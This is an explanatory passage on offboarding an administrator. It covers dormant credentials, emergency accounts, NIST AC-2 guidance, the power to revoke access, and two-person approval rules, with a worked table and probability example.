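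Administrators sometimes switch a credential off at a quiet time and wait for complaints, a method they call a "scream test". It works well for anything that runs daily. A job that prepares quarterly tax figures, however, may not fail until the end of June, when few people will connect the failure with a departure in March. It makes sense to keep a disabled account for at least as long as the longest cycle that might depend on it, with a note on how to restore it. A rule that automatically disables every account unused for 30 days causes similar trouble, because it will also disable an account used only for a quarterly job.

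The worst version of this mistake is to lock out the last administrator. The engineer may be the only person who can appoint administrators at the payments provider, or the provider may send its login codes to her phone. If the company closes her account first, it may have to spend days proving its identity to the provider. Before the company removes her access, a second administrator should log in with a separate device and complete an administrative task, such as adding and removing a test user. This test is needed because someone listed as an administrator may have a login that stopped working long ago.

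A departing administrator can also create the problem deliberately. In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the city's main network. The network kept running, but for more than a week nobody else could administer it. A jury convicted him in 2010.

### Emergency accounts

Many organisations keep an emergency account so they aren't locked out when the ordinary login system fails. The account works independently of that system, so closing the engineer's own account doesn't disable it. If she knows the emergency password, she can still get in, often with more privileges than her own account gave her.

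NIST's guidance on AC-2, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, lists emergency accounts among the types that organisations may wish to prohibit because of the increased risk. If an organisation allows them, a further rule requires the system to remove or disable them automatically after a set time. This rule covers accounts created during a crisis. NIST exempts permanent "accounts of last resort" from automatic removal, since they must still work when an outage occurs.

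The company might lock the emergency password in one safe and the device needed to use it in another, with different people holding the keys. It can alert several managers whenever anyone logs in to the emergency account. It should change the password after each use and whenever somebody who knew it leaves, so the change belongs on the engineer's checklist. Someone also has to test the account, perhaps twice a year, because otherwise the company may find out during an outage that it doesn't work.

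### Who may revoke access

The power to revoke other people's access is itself dangerous. An administrator could close an auditor's account during an investigation, or a rival's on the day of a deadline. An intruder who gains this power can shut out the people who would stop the attack. The engineer should therefore lose it early in her notice period, along with her right to create keys.

Automatic revocation can do similar harm without any malice. A program that checks 200 accounts every day and wrongly flags 0.5% of them as suspicious will cut off one innocent person a day on average. OWASP recommends linking the removal process to HR's records, which saves time and keeps some accounts from being forgotten. But a wrong leaving date would then close somebody's account early, and contractors who aren't in those records would never trigger the process.

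Requiring two people to approve an action makes abuse harder. NIST's catalogue includes two-person rules for protecting audit records, changing system configurations, deleting backups and wiping storage devices, and organisations can add other actions. Many of these actions are hard to reverse, but disabling an account usually isn't, so the company can apply a different rule to it.

| Action | Approvals | Reason |
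|---|---|---|
| Disable one ordinary account | One, with a review the same day | Speed matters, and the company can restore the account |
| Disable an administrator or many accounts at once | Two | A mistake could stop the company's work |
| Restore a removed person's access | Two | One friendly colleague could otherwise do it |
| Delete an account, log or backup | Two | The company may be unable to recover it |

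Requiring two approvals takes longer than requiring one. If each of two named people answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, independently of the other, both will do so only 81% of the time. If any two of four such people may approve, at least two will answer within ten minutes 99.6% of the time. But four people form six possible pairs, so a dishonest administrator has more chances of finding a partner.

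The rule also fails if one intruder controls both approvers' accounts, or if the software has another route that requires no approval. If a firm has only two administrators and one of them is leaving, it needs an outside director or a trusted supplier to act as the second approver.

Approvers need to understand what they are approving. If a request contains only "disable account 14", an approver may agree without knowing that account 14 runs the refund agent. Including the account's owner, its last use and the programs that depend on it would help the approver decide whether to object, but somebody has to keep that information up to date.
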